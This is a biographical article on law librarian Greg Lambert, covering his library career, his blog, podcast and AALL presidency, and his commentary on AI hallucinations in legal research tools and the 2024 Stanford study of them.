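# Greg Lambert: law librarian, knowledge-management leader and legal-technology commentator

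## Training and library career, to 2015

Greg Lambert is an American law librarian and the chief innovation officer of Jackson Walker, a Texas law firm, where he runs trials of new legal technology, including generative AI, and oversees its introduction across the firm. He holds a law degree but does not practise. Lawyers and librarians know him mainly through 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, which he co-founded in 2008, and The Geek in Review, a podcast he co-hosts. He is also a past president of the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL). When he was a guest on the law firm Seyfarth's podcast, *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, in 2021, the firm introduced the blog as one of the first on "the business of law", meaning how firms buy, staff and organise their work. Lambert thinks of himself as a "connector" of people trying new things in the industry.

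### What a law-firm librarian does

Few law-firm librarians now spend much of their time tending shelves. In a talk recorded by Crosby (2011) in *PLL Summit*, Jones Day partner Greg Castanias told librarians that they work with three groups: the people inside the firm who use the library, the firm's management, and outside vendors. Librarians find cases, statutes, company records and news for the library's users, and teach junior lawyers to find them. Vendors matter because legal information is expensive. Lambert has said that many librarians manage budgets of seven or eight figures, and a good part of the job is deciding what to buy and negotiating the price.

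Most of that money goes on legal research services, which are commercial databases of law and commentary. Lexis, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw, now a Thomson Reuters product, dominate the American market. Both date from the 1970s (Laws, Coggins and Cannan, *Universal Citation and the American Association of Law Libraries*, 2011). Before then, law libraries used print and microform. Court decisions are public documents, so a firm that subscribes to Westlaw pays largely for the indexes, classification of cases by legal point, cross-references and commentary that the publisher adds.

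The commentary is what lawyers call a secondary source, a work such as a treatise, practice guide or annotation that explains the law found in statutes and court decisions. Judges don't have to follow a treatise, but lawyers new to a subject often start with one because it picks out the few cases that matter from the hundreds that mention the topic.

A citator (KeyCite on Westlaw, Shepard's on Lexis) lists the later decisions that cite a case and shows how each one treated it. Without one, lawyers risk relying on a case that is no longer good law, because the text of a decision stays the same after a higher court overrules it.

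Knowledge management is the work of collecting and organising a firm's existing documents and experience for reuse. A firm that has drafted four hundred shipping contracts, for example, would like the next lawyer to start from the best of them. According to Crosby's notes, speakers at the same 2011 meeting described knowledge management as a way to compete, because a firm needs to make its young lawyers as capable as possible as fast as possible. Firms often group this work with the library and research under the name "knowledge services", the phrase in the title Lambert held from 2015.

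### From the Army to the Oklahoma Supreme Court

Lambert took a bachelor's degree in history at Cameron University, in Oklahoma, according to Jackson Walker's *Greg Lambert, Our Own Man in the Know* (2018), and then a law degree and a master's in library and information studies at the University of Oklahoma. He served in the US Army before law school. The Practising Law Institute's summary of a podcast interview, *Greg Lambert on Law Librarians and Legal Technology* (2025), mentions that he worked as a programmer at the university library while he was a law student in the 1990s. By the end of the decade he was working for the Oklahoma Supreme Court on a project that required roughly this mix of legal, library and programming skills.

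The Oklahoma Supreme Court wanted to put its decisions online for free, but American lawyers traditionally cite cases by volume and page in a printed series, usually one published by a private company. In Oklahoma that company was West Publishing, the original owner of Westlaw. Even if the court had posted every opinion it had issued, lawyers would still have needed West's page numbers to cite them in a brief. Neutral citation removes that need by having the court number its opinions by year and order of issue, and number the paragraphs within each one. For example, "1890 OK 1" identifies the court's first opinion of 1890 in any book or database.

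Peter Martin, a Cornell law professor, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Neutral Citation, Court Web Sites, and Access to Authoritative Case Law* (2007). By his account, the pressure was financial. Oklahoma's county law libraries had run up unpaid bills to West, and the justices saw a large benefit in no longer relying on the company for the state's own case law. In January 1997 the court hired Kevin King as its first director of information systems. King drew up the plan and persuaded the court to extend neutral citation to earlier decisions. The resulting rule required the new form for decisions issued after 1 May 1997 and strongly encouraged it for all earlier ones.

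That second clause created most of the work, because lawyers could not use neutral citations for old cases until somebody had built a complete archive of them and numbered every decision and paragraph. The state legislature had also made the Supreme Court responsible for supplying the county libraries, and a first survey found key reference collections out of date in more than half of the seventy-seven. The court decided to handle the two problems together and hired one librarian, Lambert, to oversee both. According to Martin, Lambert worked with King for three and a half years, until both left in July 2002, so he would have arrived around the start of 1999.

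By the time they left, the Oklahoma State Courts Network (OSCN) held every decision of the Supreme Court since 1890, the Court of Criminal Appeals since 1908 and the Court of Civil Appeals since 1968, along with the state's statutes, court rules and attorney general opinions. The site also had a simple citator, which its builders named the "citationizer". The site linked each opinion to the earlier cases and statutes it mentioned and indexed those links, so a reader who opened a case saw a table of the later documents that cited it, with notes such as "Discussed at length". A lawyer could submit a list of citations or a whole brief for checking, and could convert West's volume and page numbers into the neutral form. The notes that Martin quotes show how much a later court discussed a case, while a full commercial citator also shows whether the court treated it negatively.

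Jackson Walker's firm biography, *Greg Lambert*, overstates his role by saying he "led" the court's initiative. The blueprint was King's, and the citation rule had been in force for well over a year when Lambert arrived. Justice Yvonne Kauger, who was chief justice when the court hired King, wrote the foreword to the paper by Laws and colleagues and named four people: King, Lambert (as the court's library and information services director), Justice Joseph Watt and herself. Lambert's own accounts are the most modest. In 2015 he spoke of "helping in the completion and maintaining" of the network and called it one of his proudest achievements, adding that the pay was terrible. Martin drew partly on an email from Lambert but also interviewed King and Kauger, and the three accounts are consistent: Lambert joined a project already under way and was one of the two staff members who built it.

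The Oklahoma Supreme Court's order *In re Official Publication of Decisions*, which took effect on 1 January 2014, revoked West's sixty-year-old designation as official publisher and made the versions on OSCN official. In *Oklahoma Makes Its Digital Decisions The Official Versions* (2014), Lambert wrote that he was proud to have played "a small part". Martin was also pleased, but in his 2014 post *Oklahoma Makes It Official* he pointed out that Oklahoma marked a final decision with an image of the court's seal, which anyone could paste back into an altered file, whereas Arkansas and New Mexico used digital signatures that let readers detect tampering.

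### The flooded library in Houston

Lambert went next to the University of Houston, where Tropical Storm Allison had wrecked the law library in June 2001. The campus buildings are connected by utility tunnels, whose pumps empty into storm drains that run to Brays Bayou. When the bayou filled, the pumps could no longer drain the tunnels. The tunnels flooded, the basement doors gave way, and by morning the library's lower level was under twelve feet of water, according to University of Houston Law Center's *The First Fifty Years*. Gary Hartman, in an email written from the university a few days later and preserved in *U of Houston Law Library* (Mersky and Hartman, 2001), gave the depth as eight feet, for forty-eight hours. He listed the government documents, the state collection and all the microfiche among the material under water.

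The library counted more than 170,000 lost volumes, including a celebrated collection on admiralty law. Salvage workers saved 102 of the 306 boxes of Judge John R. Brown's papers. O'Quinn Law Library (2016), the library's own retrospective, puts the damage at $30 million, of which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) approved $21.4 million to restore the collection through separate projects for microfiche and books. Federal rules governed how the library could spend the money, and replacing the collection took until 2007. Spencer Simons, who became the library's director in January 2004, said in Briefcase's *Years of Dedication*, an article in the law school's magazine, that the work required skills in accounting, contracts, negotiation, book selection, warehousing, trucking and planning where everything would go.

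Jackson Walker states that Lambert "managed the reconstruction", but the dates show that he cannot have managed the whole project. He left Oklahoma in July 2002 and had joined a law firm by about 2004, so he spent at most two years in Houston, starting a year after the flood and leaving about three years before the work ended. According to Briefcase, Simons had the task of replacing the books. Lambert most likely managed part of the earlier rebuilding, which may still have been a large job, but neither the firm nor the university specifies which part.

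### King & Spalding and the 2010 talk

Lambert managed the library and the records department at King & Spalding, a large firm with roots in Atlanta, for eight years. His later employer, Jackson Walker, says he joined in 2012, which would put the start of those eight years in 2004. Martin's footnotes show him at King & Spalding by June 2006. Legal Talk Network's *Greg Lambert*, a note from his time as AALL president, places the eight years immediately before it was written, which would keep him at King & Spalding until about 2017. Jackson Walker's date is more reliable, and it fits Lambert's own statement in 2015 that he had changed jobs a couple of years before.

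The firm let Lambert work across departments, beyond his job title, and he built products that shared information between the library, records, knowledge management, marketing and the partners. This work won him a best-use-of-technology award from AALL and Thomson Reuters. He says he habitually looks at unrelated items and tries to design a process that ties them together, so that the result is worth more than the parts.

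In 2010 Scott Preston, who worked in law-firm IT, described on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog an argument he and Lambert had over beers about who should oversee a firm's information. Preston thought it should come together under the chief information officer, while Lambert was convinced that it belonged under library services. They did not settle the argument, but they agreed that technology staff care more about designing and maintaining systems and librarians more about finding and using what is in them. Preston also complained that the two departments negotiated separately with vendors and often bought the same information twice.

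Lambert took the subject to a larger audience that July, at the first Private Law Libraries Summit, a meeting in Denver for law-firm librarians. The official theme was change as opportunity, but Jean O'Grady, who writes the law-library blog Dewey B Strategic, remembered the mood as "fear and bewilderment"; firms were still affected by the recession, and some vendors were offering to take over library work altogether. Lambert's talk was called "Expanding Your Role: How to Reach the C Level", meaning executives whose titles begin with "chief".

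According to Dewey B Strategic, Lambert argued that for twenty years librarians had repeatedly brought new things into their firms, and the firms had then given someone else the job of running them. O'Grady's examples are the firm's first internet connection, knowledge management, competitive intelligence (research on rival firms and prospective clients) and formal professional development. The people hired to lead these efforts then rose to the executive level. O'Grady adds that fewer than 1% of law firms' C-level leaders had begun their careers as librarians.

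That figure comes in a parenthesis with no source, and it is not clear whether it was Lambert's or O'Grady's. It could not prove the point alone, because librarians are a small share of a firm's staff and one would expect few of them at the top even if firms promoted them fairly. The claim about the pattern is more interesting because it offers a mechanism, in which the librarian starts a service, the service becomes important, and the firm takes that importance as a reason to bring in a different kind of manager. But the claim rests on the experience of people in the trade, and nobody in this exchange counted cases.

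### Jackson Walker

Lambert moved to Jackson Walker in 2012 as director of library and research services, and became its chief knowledge services officer in February 2015. The post covered the library, research and knowledge services. He also acted as a go-between for other departments on business development, competitive intelligence and knowledge management. The firm's current biography adds the conflicts team, which checks whether a prospective client's interests clash with those of an existing one. He may have taken on that team later, since the firm's 2018 profile omits it. Technically Legal's *Greg Lambert on the Importance of the 21st Century Law Librarian* (2021) mentions it, along with intake, the process of opening files for new clients.

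It is less clear what he changed in his first three years. In a 2015 interview with O'Grady, he mentioned hiring several people, whom he gave a lot of freedom, and aligning his department's work with the firm's practice groups (the teams of lawyers in one field, such as tax or energy). Asked whether the promotion had brought him projects that people had not known he could do, he said it had not so far. He had ideas to pitch, but would have pitched them whatever his title. This is slightly at odds with his 2010 talk, which was largely about the importance of the title, though he also insisted in the interview that librarians had to be in the room when a firm set its strategy.

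When explaining his own career, Lambert talked more about people than about library skills. He said the blog had helped by introducing him to industry leaders, so when one of their names came up in a strategy meeting, he could offer to call them. He admitted that this might sound shallow. He also credited the Bradys, an informal group that began with four people named Greg, Jan, Cindy and Marsha. It grew to eleven people from libraries, marketing, pricing, IT and knowledge management, who traded ideas and complaints. He advised younger colleagues to take some risks, explain their aim to the people affected, and accept credit when the risks worked out. This is one successful man's account, and it doesn't show how well the approach works in general, because librarians who did the same without advancing were not interviewed about it.

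Lambert argued in Dewey B Strategic that law firms would always need people to organise information and bargain with its suppliers, but that this need was no longer enough to justify a whole department. He compared the future of the job to the "law and economics" and "law and religion" courses of his student days. It would be "library and" something, and each librarian would have to find out what the firm was failing to do and fill the gap. He thought librarians were among a firm's best judges of risk because they knew what its lawyers needed and also knew the companies selling it to them.

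## The blog, the library association and the podcast, 2008 to 2022

### Three people at lunch

3 Geeks and a Law Blog began over a lunch at which Lambert, Toby Brown and Lisa Salazar complained about the state of legal technology. According to the blog, Salazar told the other two that they should start a blog and that she could set it up in 15 minutes, and then she did. She was a lawyer who ran internet marketing for a large firm and could also write code and design pages. Brown, a former director of the Utah State Bar, worked on knowledge management and on alternative fees, which are any fees not charged by the hour. Lambert, then at King & Spalding, brought library expertise. Their one rule was to write about whatever interested them.

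They were interested in the administration of large firms, including how they market themselves, set prices and move information around. Few people wrote publicly about this in 2008, and many of those who knew most about it were staff whose time firms do not bill to clients. One of the earliest posts on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog is probably Lambert's, since its author defers to Brown on fees and calls himself "the non-billable guy". Lawyers were then debating whether to replace hourly billing with flat rates, and he wanted to know what the change would mean for non-billable staff like him.

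The tone of 3 Geeks and a Law Blog was often silly. In the spring of 2010 the bloggers ran an April Fools' story about the US Supreme Court selling advertising space in its opinions, and an open letter advising an unborn Lexis product to announce its price before its "parents" sent out the sales staff. That spring Lambert also used the blog to attack *The National Jurist*'s ranking of law-school libraries. The magazine had based half of each score on the number of volumes and titles and a fifth on the number of seats per student. It defined a good library by comfort, accessibility, convenience and new technology, which he thought described a Barnes & Noble. He wanted legal materials he could reach quickly and librarians who could help him find the rest.

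The legal research company Fastcase put Lambert on its first Fastcase 50 list of innovators in 2011, and the American Bar Association's magazine added the blog to its Blawg 100 Hall of Fame ("blawg" means law blog) in 2014, according to ABA Journal's *3 Geeks and a Law Blog*.

### The shrinking library

*The American Lawyer* headlined its 2016 library survey "Downsizing continues at law firm libraries". Jean O'Grady objected that this was old news in Dewey B Strategic's *Yes Libraries are Shrinking Now What?* Lambert had been writing about shrinking libraries for six years by then, and he worried more about who ran them than about their size.

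Around 2010, after Morrison & Foerster put its library under the marketing department, Lambert argued on 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, much as in his Denver talk, that firms took over what librarians had started. But on the blog he put much of the blame on the librarians then in charge, and asked what they had been doing while the heads of IT and marketing won executive posts. In his view, perhaps the biggest injustice was that librarians had let IT claim the title "information officer" when IT mostly ran technology.

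In *So What Is Wrong With Law Firm Libraries* (2014), he added a second explanation, which he called the "one-veto" effect. Nearly every partner may agree to give up a service, but if one objects, the library has to keep paying for it. Firms therefore told librarians to keep costs down without giving them the final word on what to buy, so a library can look wasteful even when its manager knows exactly what to cut. In the librarians' defence, he wrote that most libraries cost less than 2% of a firm's revenue and some less than 1%. He gave no source for the figures, and they would show only that libraries are cheap. He conceded that librarians generally had trouble showing a return on the money.

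Lambert was relaxed about library floor space. In a talk in Canada, described in *Canadian Association of Law Libraries 2014 Conference* (2014), he told librarians to think of the library as everything within three feet of them as they walked through the building. He had tried something similar at Jackson Walker. *Espresso Machines are Lousy Substitutes* (2016) reports that the library in his largest office had shrunk from about 6,000 square feet to none. He had moved the books into the practice areas because, he said, lawyers do not leave their floors, and some had never used the fancy coffee machine one floor away. He thought the arrangement worked very well but offered no measure of it.

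In that post he criticized a newspaper article about another firm, Kilpatrick, which had turned its library into a collaboration space with lattes. He did not mind the loss of the shelves, but he noticed that nobody from the library appeared in the article to explain what would happen to the research service. He had heard that this was probably because the library's long-serving head had left and not been replaced. He predicted that firms that left such posts empty would save money for a while and then suffer for years.

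Outsourcing was a more direct threat. An outside company employs the librarians, sometimes the firm's own former staff, and sells their services to the firm. In *Law Firm Libraries Cannot Simply Be A Service* (2016), Lambert accepted that this made sense for some firms, but worried that others would do it because their rivals had. A contractor could supply good service, a well-kept budget and quick answers, but he called these "a floor, not a ceiling". He doubted that a contractor could do more, such as improve the firm's conflicts checks or its background research on partners it wanted to hire. He argued that contract staff would turn over and would never quite belong to the firm. He also told firms with a bad library director to replace the director and keep the library.

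He did not compare any outsourced library with one that stayed in-house, and as the head of an in-house library he had an interest in the answer. He may also have had experience as a contractor. In a 2017 speech he listed his career as academic, government, "outsourced consultant" and law firm, in that order. The consulting most likely refers to his work with the flooded library in Houston, which came between the Oklahoma court and King & Spalding. That would also explain why he wrote in 2010 that he had not been an academic law librarian for over ten years.

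### President of the law librarians

The American Association of Law Libraries is the national professional body for people who work in law-school, court, government and law-firm libraries. It had more than 4,100 members in 2018. An eleven-member executive board decides its policy and strategy, and nearly 1,200 members voted in the 2017 election, according to the University of Colorado's *Selden Elected to Association of Law Libraries Executive Board* (2017). Members elect a vice president, who serves a year in that office, a year as president and a year as immediate past president. Lambert sat on the board in 2013–14. He became vice president in 2016, was president from July 2017 to July 2018, and stayed on the board until 2019.

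Early in 2016, before Lambert took office, AALL asked its members whether to rename it the Association for Legal Information. In *Time to Be the Change* (2016) he announced that he would vote yes, but the proposal failed. He argued that acquiring, storing, cataloguing and distributing information would remain the core of the job but would become a commodity. The value would come from the work that librarians had added, turning information into knowledge and eventually into expertise. He also thought it was out of date for librarians to keep debating which department they belonged in when firms had started to ask whether librarians belonged in the firm at all. He believed a new name would help the association lead the change and bring in specialists from other fields.

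A member writing in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, sympathised with librarians who needed a different title to win respect, but preferred "American Association of Law Librarians". That name would have kept the initials and emphasised people instead of institutions. It was arguably closer to Lambert's own view, since he had said for years that the library was the librarian. In February members rejected the association's proposed new name by 1,998 votes to 496, as the law-library blog post *American Association of Law Libraries* (2016) reported. That October AALL introduced a new logo and the tagline "Your Legal Knowledge Network", which Lambert explained to the blog's readers.

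Lambert's view of the association's problems stayed largely the same after the defeat. In his speech on becoming president in Austin, which he published in *My Remarks and Highlights from AALL* (2017), he told members that the association was still losing more people than it gained. The recession had cut library jobs, baby boomers were retiring, and law schools had begun to contract. AALL had coped by reducing its staff and spending, but he did not believe that an organisation could prosper by making cuts. He wanted new revenue, a way to keep retired members involved, and programmes for people who did not think of themselves as law librarians. This last idea was close to the reasoning behind the failed name.

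The other half of his plan was publicity. AALL had hired a public relations firm and would send its members' writing to the press. He urged members to produce white papers and to publish where the people who ran their firms and schools would read their work. The association was also building a knowledge management system, overhauling its website and preparing a one-day course on competitive intelligence. Several of these projects were under way when he spoke, so it is unclear how many he started. As president-elect he telephoned new members, and as president he appointed a special committee to review the association's awards and create new ones. Cassie Walker, a law librarian at Southern Methodist University, chaired the committee, according to her CV. He also appeared on local television in Texas, his home state, after AALL ruled out holding future conferences there because of the state's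 laws on gay and transgender people.

A dispute with LexisNexis took up the end of his term. On 7 June 2018 a lawyer for AALL (2018) wrote to the company about a sales policy that members had been reporting since the previous July. The policy required law firms to buy a licence for Lexis Advance, the company's main legal research service, before they could buy other LexisNexis products, such as the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*, the Law360 news titles or the Lex Machina analytics tool. Firms had long been able to buy these products individually.

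Competition lawyers call this tying. A seller requires customers who need one product to take another that they might not choose, and American courts usually ask whether the seller has market power over the first product. Lambert addressed that question in a blog post quoted in LawNext's *Law Librarians Accuse LexisNexis of Anticompetitive Sales Practices* (2018), where he wrote that Lexis had a "choke-hold" on legal news because it owned Law360 and controlled access to many of the big legal newspapers. In *For Law Librarians and Firms, LexisNexis Dispute Could Have Serious Ramifications*, Lambert (2018) compared the policy to a shop that will sell you a refrigerator only if you first pay for the right to buy an oven. Unlike a shopper, who can go to another store, a firm that relied on Westlaw instead of Lexis Advance had nowhere else to get Law360. He put the extra cost at tens of thousands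 of dollars at least, and possibly six figures or more for a large firm.

He was less convincing about the company's motive. He wrote that the policy made no sense unless Lexis was supporting a product that could not sell on its own, but a company might bundle a product that already sells well to sell more of it. LexisNexis declined to comment to LawNext. Its representatives met AALL in Chicago in early July but would not discuss specifics, citing confidentiality agreements with customers. The June letter had included a request for talks in preference to legal or commercial action. By the end of July Lambert, now immediate past president, had written that AALL preferred to keep talking but would consider "all legal and commercial options".

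### The Geek in Review

Lambert started a podcast, *The Geek In Review*, the same summer, and its third episode is dated 5 July 2018. His co-host, Marlene Gebauer, works on innovation in large law firms and had been a guest writer on the blog. The programme is now weekly and usually runs for 35 to 55 minutes. Podfriend lists 355 episodes up to 1 June 2026. In most of them the hosts interview one or two guests, and they close by asking what the guest expects to change in the next few years, which they call the crystal ball question.

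Guests include law professors, librarians, consultants and law firm managers, but many have something to sell. Of the nine episodes from 6 April to 1 June 2026, five had a guest from a company that supplies legal software, legal data or e-discovery (searching electronic documents for a lawsuit). The other four featured consultants, a staffing company and the co-founder of a law firm. The bloggers refuse sponsored posts, but the podcast takes sponsorship. Most of the recent episodes include thanks to Legal Technology Hub, which publishes a guide to legal technology products, and some open with a spot for it, as in The Geek in Review's *Law Librarians Take the Lead* (2025).

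Sponsoring the programme is different from paying to appear as a guest, and the episode notes do not name the guests' companies as sponsors. The larger problem is that a founder's description of a product in an interview is good evidence of what the company was claiming at the time but poor evidence that the product works. Many of the notes also retell the guest's case in warm terms, so a careless reader could mistake a vendor's opinion for Lambert's.

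Lambert's own questions are easier to use. In the 2026 notes he tends to ask about money and organisation, such as what happens to a firm that bills by the hour when its lawyers need fewer hours, or whether small firms face different limits from large ones. These are buyer's questions that a salesperson might not raise. He seldom asks for an error rate, though. When he brought up a firm's report that 91% of its lawyers had adopted AI, it was the guest, an executive at the AI company Legora, who cautioned that login counts are only a partial measure. Lambert and Gebauer are more openly sceptical when they talk without a guest, particularly about vendors' claims to have solved legal research.

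Lambert left much less on record about AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. His biography at Jackson Walker lists a 2020 panel called "Moving Beyond all the AI Hype" at Legalweek, a large legal-technology conference, but does not include what he said there. Kira Systems, which sold machine-learning software for reviewing contracts, sponsored the panel. In early 2020 the podcast also covered a collection of essays for law librarians about the AI tools on sale and their risks and ethics. Lambert's closest approach to a forecast about AI in these years was probably his 2016 prediction that gathering and distributing legal information would become a commodity. He was writing about outsourcing and the reorganisation of law firms, and did not mention AI.

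## AI errors in legal research and the Stanford study, 2023 to mid-2025

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, Lambert wrote *AI Hallucinations in Legal Research Are a Serious Problem … for Now* (2023) for The Texas Lawbook. He called the problem very real, very serious and "most likely very temporary". That June, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan had sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) still uses the case as the standard example in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

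### Hallucination and the first remedies

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. It learns from training which continuations are likely, but on its own it does not look anything up. Because legal citations have a rigid format, a model can easily produce a plausible name, volume and page number for a case that does not exist. This is called a hallucination, a word lawyers also use for the subtler error of citing a real case for a statement it does not support.

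Legal research companies responded with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a database for documents that seem to match the lawyer's question, then gives the question and text from those documents to a language model, which uses the text to write its answer. If a lawyer asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can take the date from a retrieved document instead of relying on what it learned in training. The search may still return the wrong documents, or the model may misread the right ones.

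Lambert knew that RAG reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them, but in 2023 the tools' slowness seemed to bother him just as much. Basic questions took three to five minutes, and a lawyer who wanted to refine one had to start over and wait again. He thought this made the tools "almost unusable". He did not name the products, and the best-known ones were not yet on sale. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI that October, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research followed in November. By the next spring, Lexis+ AI users could ask follow-up questions in the same conversation, so at least that part of his complaint was out of date.

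His hopes for a better method came from three technologists at the British law firm Travers Smith, who had been guests on his podcast. In *Hallucination is the last thing you need*, Curran, Bethell and Lansley (2023) tested whether OpenAI's models could reproduce quotations from judgments word for word. In one example, the model text-davinci-003 replaced Lord Denning's remark that some contract clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them with an invented sentence about "justness". Lambert reported that only about 1 in 20 results had the right quotation, which he called unacceptable for legal research. But the models had no database to search, so the test is a poor guide to the RAG tools he had just been describing.

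Curran proposed treating a much-cited quotation as a single unit, or "multi-token", so that a model would have to reproduce Denning's sentence exactly or not at all. Lambert thought this might be a big step in the right direction and might also make answers faster, though he said it was "still in the theoretical stage".

Curran and colleagues were more cautious in their paper, conceding that the text leading up to a quotation differs in every judgment, that a lawyer may need only part of the quotation, and that a model might insert the whole quotation where it was irrelevant. The last problem is serious because an accurate quotation attached to the wrong point is still a hallucination in the second sense. It is unclear whether Travers Smith ever built such a model. The Lexis and Westlaw tools used RAG, and Lambert did not mention multi-tokens when he wrote about those tools in 2024.

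### What the Stanford researchers did

By early 2024 the vendors were making strong claims for RAG. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to nearly zero. A team based mainly at Stanford University tested these claims and announced its results on 23 May 2024. A revised version followed a week later, and the journal version is Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*

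The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar-exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

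People with legal training scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no authority for its key points, and accurate if it was correct and properly supported. A fourth scorer independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the earlier marks 85% of the time.

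| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that GPT-4, the general model the researchers used for comparison, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. GPT-4 had no database, and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless it had to, which may have led it to answer some questions it would sensibly have declined. All these figures date from the spring of 2024, when the researchers tested Westlaw's tool in the last week of May and the others in March and April. LexisNexis has since replaced the version they tested.

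Few of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe were invented cases like those in *Mata*. Westlaw's tool produced a statement that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. When asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it returned a real case by a different judge. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while 61% of Westlaw's involved faulty reasoning, often about relevant documents, which better searching would not have fixed.

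### Lambert's objections

Lambert criticised the first version on LinkedIn and returned to it after the revision in *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, under the heading "Stanford and Unclean Hands". (HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI.) He mainly objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The May 23 version covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, and left out the Westlaw tool, which searches cases and statutes.

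Thomson Reuters made the same point in a statement that Price (2024) reprinted in *New Findings*. It said that Practical Law was not intended for researching primary law and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for the job. The objection was fair, and Practical Law's 62% rate of incomplete answers supports it. But using the right tool did not help Thomson Reuters much, because Westlaw's tool answered about twice as many questions accurately as Practical Law but also hallucinated about twice as often.

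The researchers had wanted to test Westlaw's tool from the start. They say Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access and granted it only after they released their results. Lambert replied that the company had not singled out Stanford, because it had not given the tool to any academic institution. Both accounts can be true, and Magesh and colleagues also state that only law firms could use the tool at the time.

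He also objected that the first version left this explanation until page 9 instead of putting it at the front. He was right about the placement, since readers who saw only the headline figures would not have known that Thomson Reuters's main research tool was missing. Even the journal version mentions the three refusals only in an endnote.

His most serious charge was that the team appeared to have published early to pressure Thomson Reuters into giving access, "which did work", and he thought this fell short of the ethics he expected from such an institution. The timing fits, because the team began running questions on Westlaw's tool on the day of the announcement, but he offered no other evidence. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had registered their questions in March and finished the other tests in April, so they had a paper to publish whether or not Thomson Reuters changed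 its mind.

Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer for North America and the UK, told Law360 that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). Magesh and colleagues wrote that none of the vendors had yet provided clear evidence for its claims.

Lambert's criticism of the questions was weaker. He wrote that they "often included false statements" and so were biased towards finding the tools' vulnerabilities, though he added that this was not a bad thing. Only 22 of the 202 questions had a false premise, and the tools did best on those. He was right that the set was hard, as the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions. They warned that their rates do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. Someone looking up a familiar rule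 in 2024 would probably have seen fewer errors than the table suggests.

Lambert pointed out that one false statement made a whole five-point answer a hallucination, even if the other four points were sound. If an answer makes five statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. A tool that gets one statement in twenty wrong would therefore fail on nearly one answer in four. With eight statements, the chance that all are right falls to 66%.

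This affects the comparison between the tools, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. But length can't explain all the differences, since Practical Law's tool wrote the shortest answers and, when it answered directly, hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Real errors also tend to cluster, because one misread case can make several statements wrong, so length probably matters less than in the example.

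The argument for the strict rule is that a lawyer doesn't know which of the five statements is false and has to check them all. If the false one reverses the holding of a case and ends up in a brief, it can mislead a court however good the other four are. An error rate per statement would still have been a useful addition, because it would show whether Westlaw's tool was error-prone or just gave long answers.

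Still, Lambert called the revised study "rigorous and insightful" and told vendors to take it seriously. He agreed that lawyers still had to check the tools' answers against the actual documents. He wrote that RAG was a stop-gap and that users would need better ways to steer the search and refine what it retrieved. He mocked vendors for "bending themselves into pretzels" to advertise some version of "hallucination-free" when everyone knew that hallucination was "a feature, not a bug" of generative AI. That view is hard to reconcile with his phrase "very temporary" from less than a year earlier.

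Vendors' advertising became more careful. By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was writing about reducing the risk of hallucination and giving lawyers sources they could verify. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has compared vendors' past and present marketing. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises his finding that most of them overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly.

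### Who should test the tools

Lambert wanted independent researchers to test legal AI products, but he told Steven Lerner of Law360 Pulse that the Stanford study might have "put a stain" on academics doing this work. He suggested programmes at Vanderbilt and Berkeley that he thought the industry would trust more. He also said law firms already had a "gut check" from their long relationships with vendors, though he conceded that this might not be the best method. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the large firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work.

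Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Lerner that companies should supply evidence for their claims and that law firms should use their buying power to demand it. He thought the burden should not fall on academics. Four law librarians from Harvard, Ohio State and the University of Oklahoma proposed their own test, built on legal research tasks.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a later comparison in October 2025. LLRX reports that three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, while ChatGPT scored 80% and a comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT could retrieve sources by searching the web, which made the comparison fairer to it than the Stanford study was to GPT-4. Scores fell by 14 points on surveys of the law in many states. The results, which date from July 2025, do not show whether Westlaw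 or Lexis had improved, because neither was tested.

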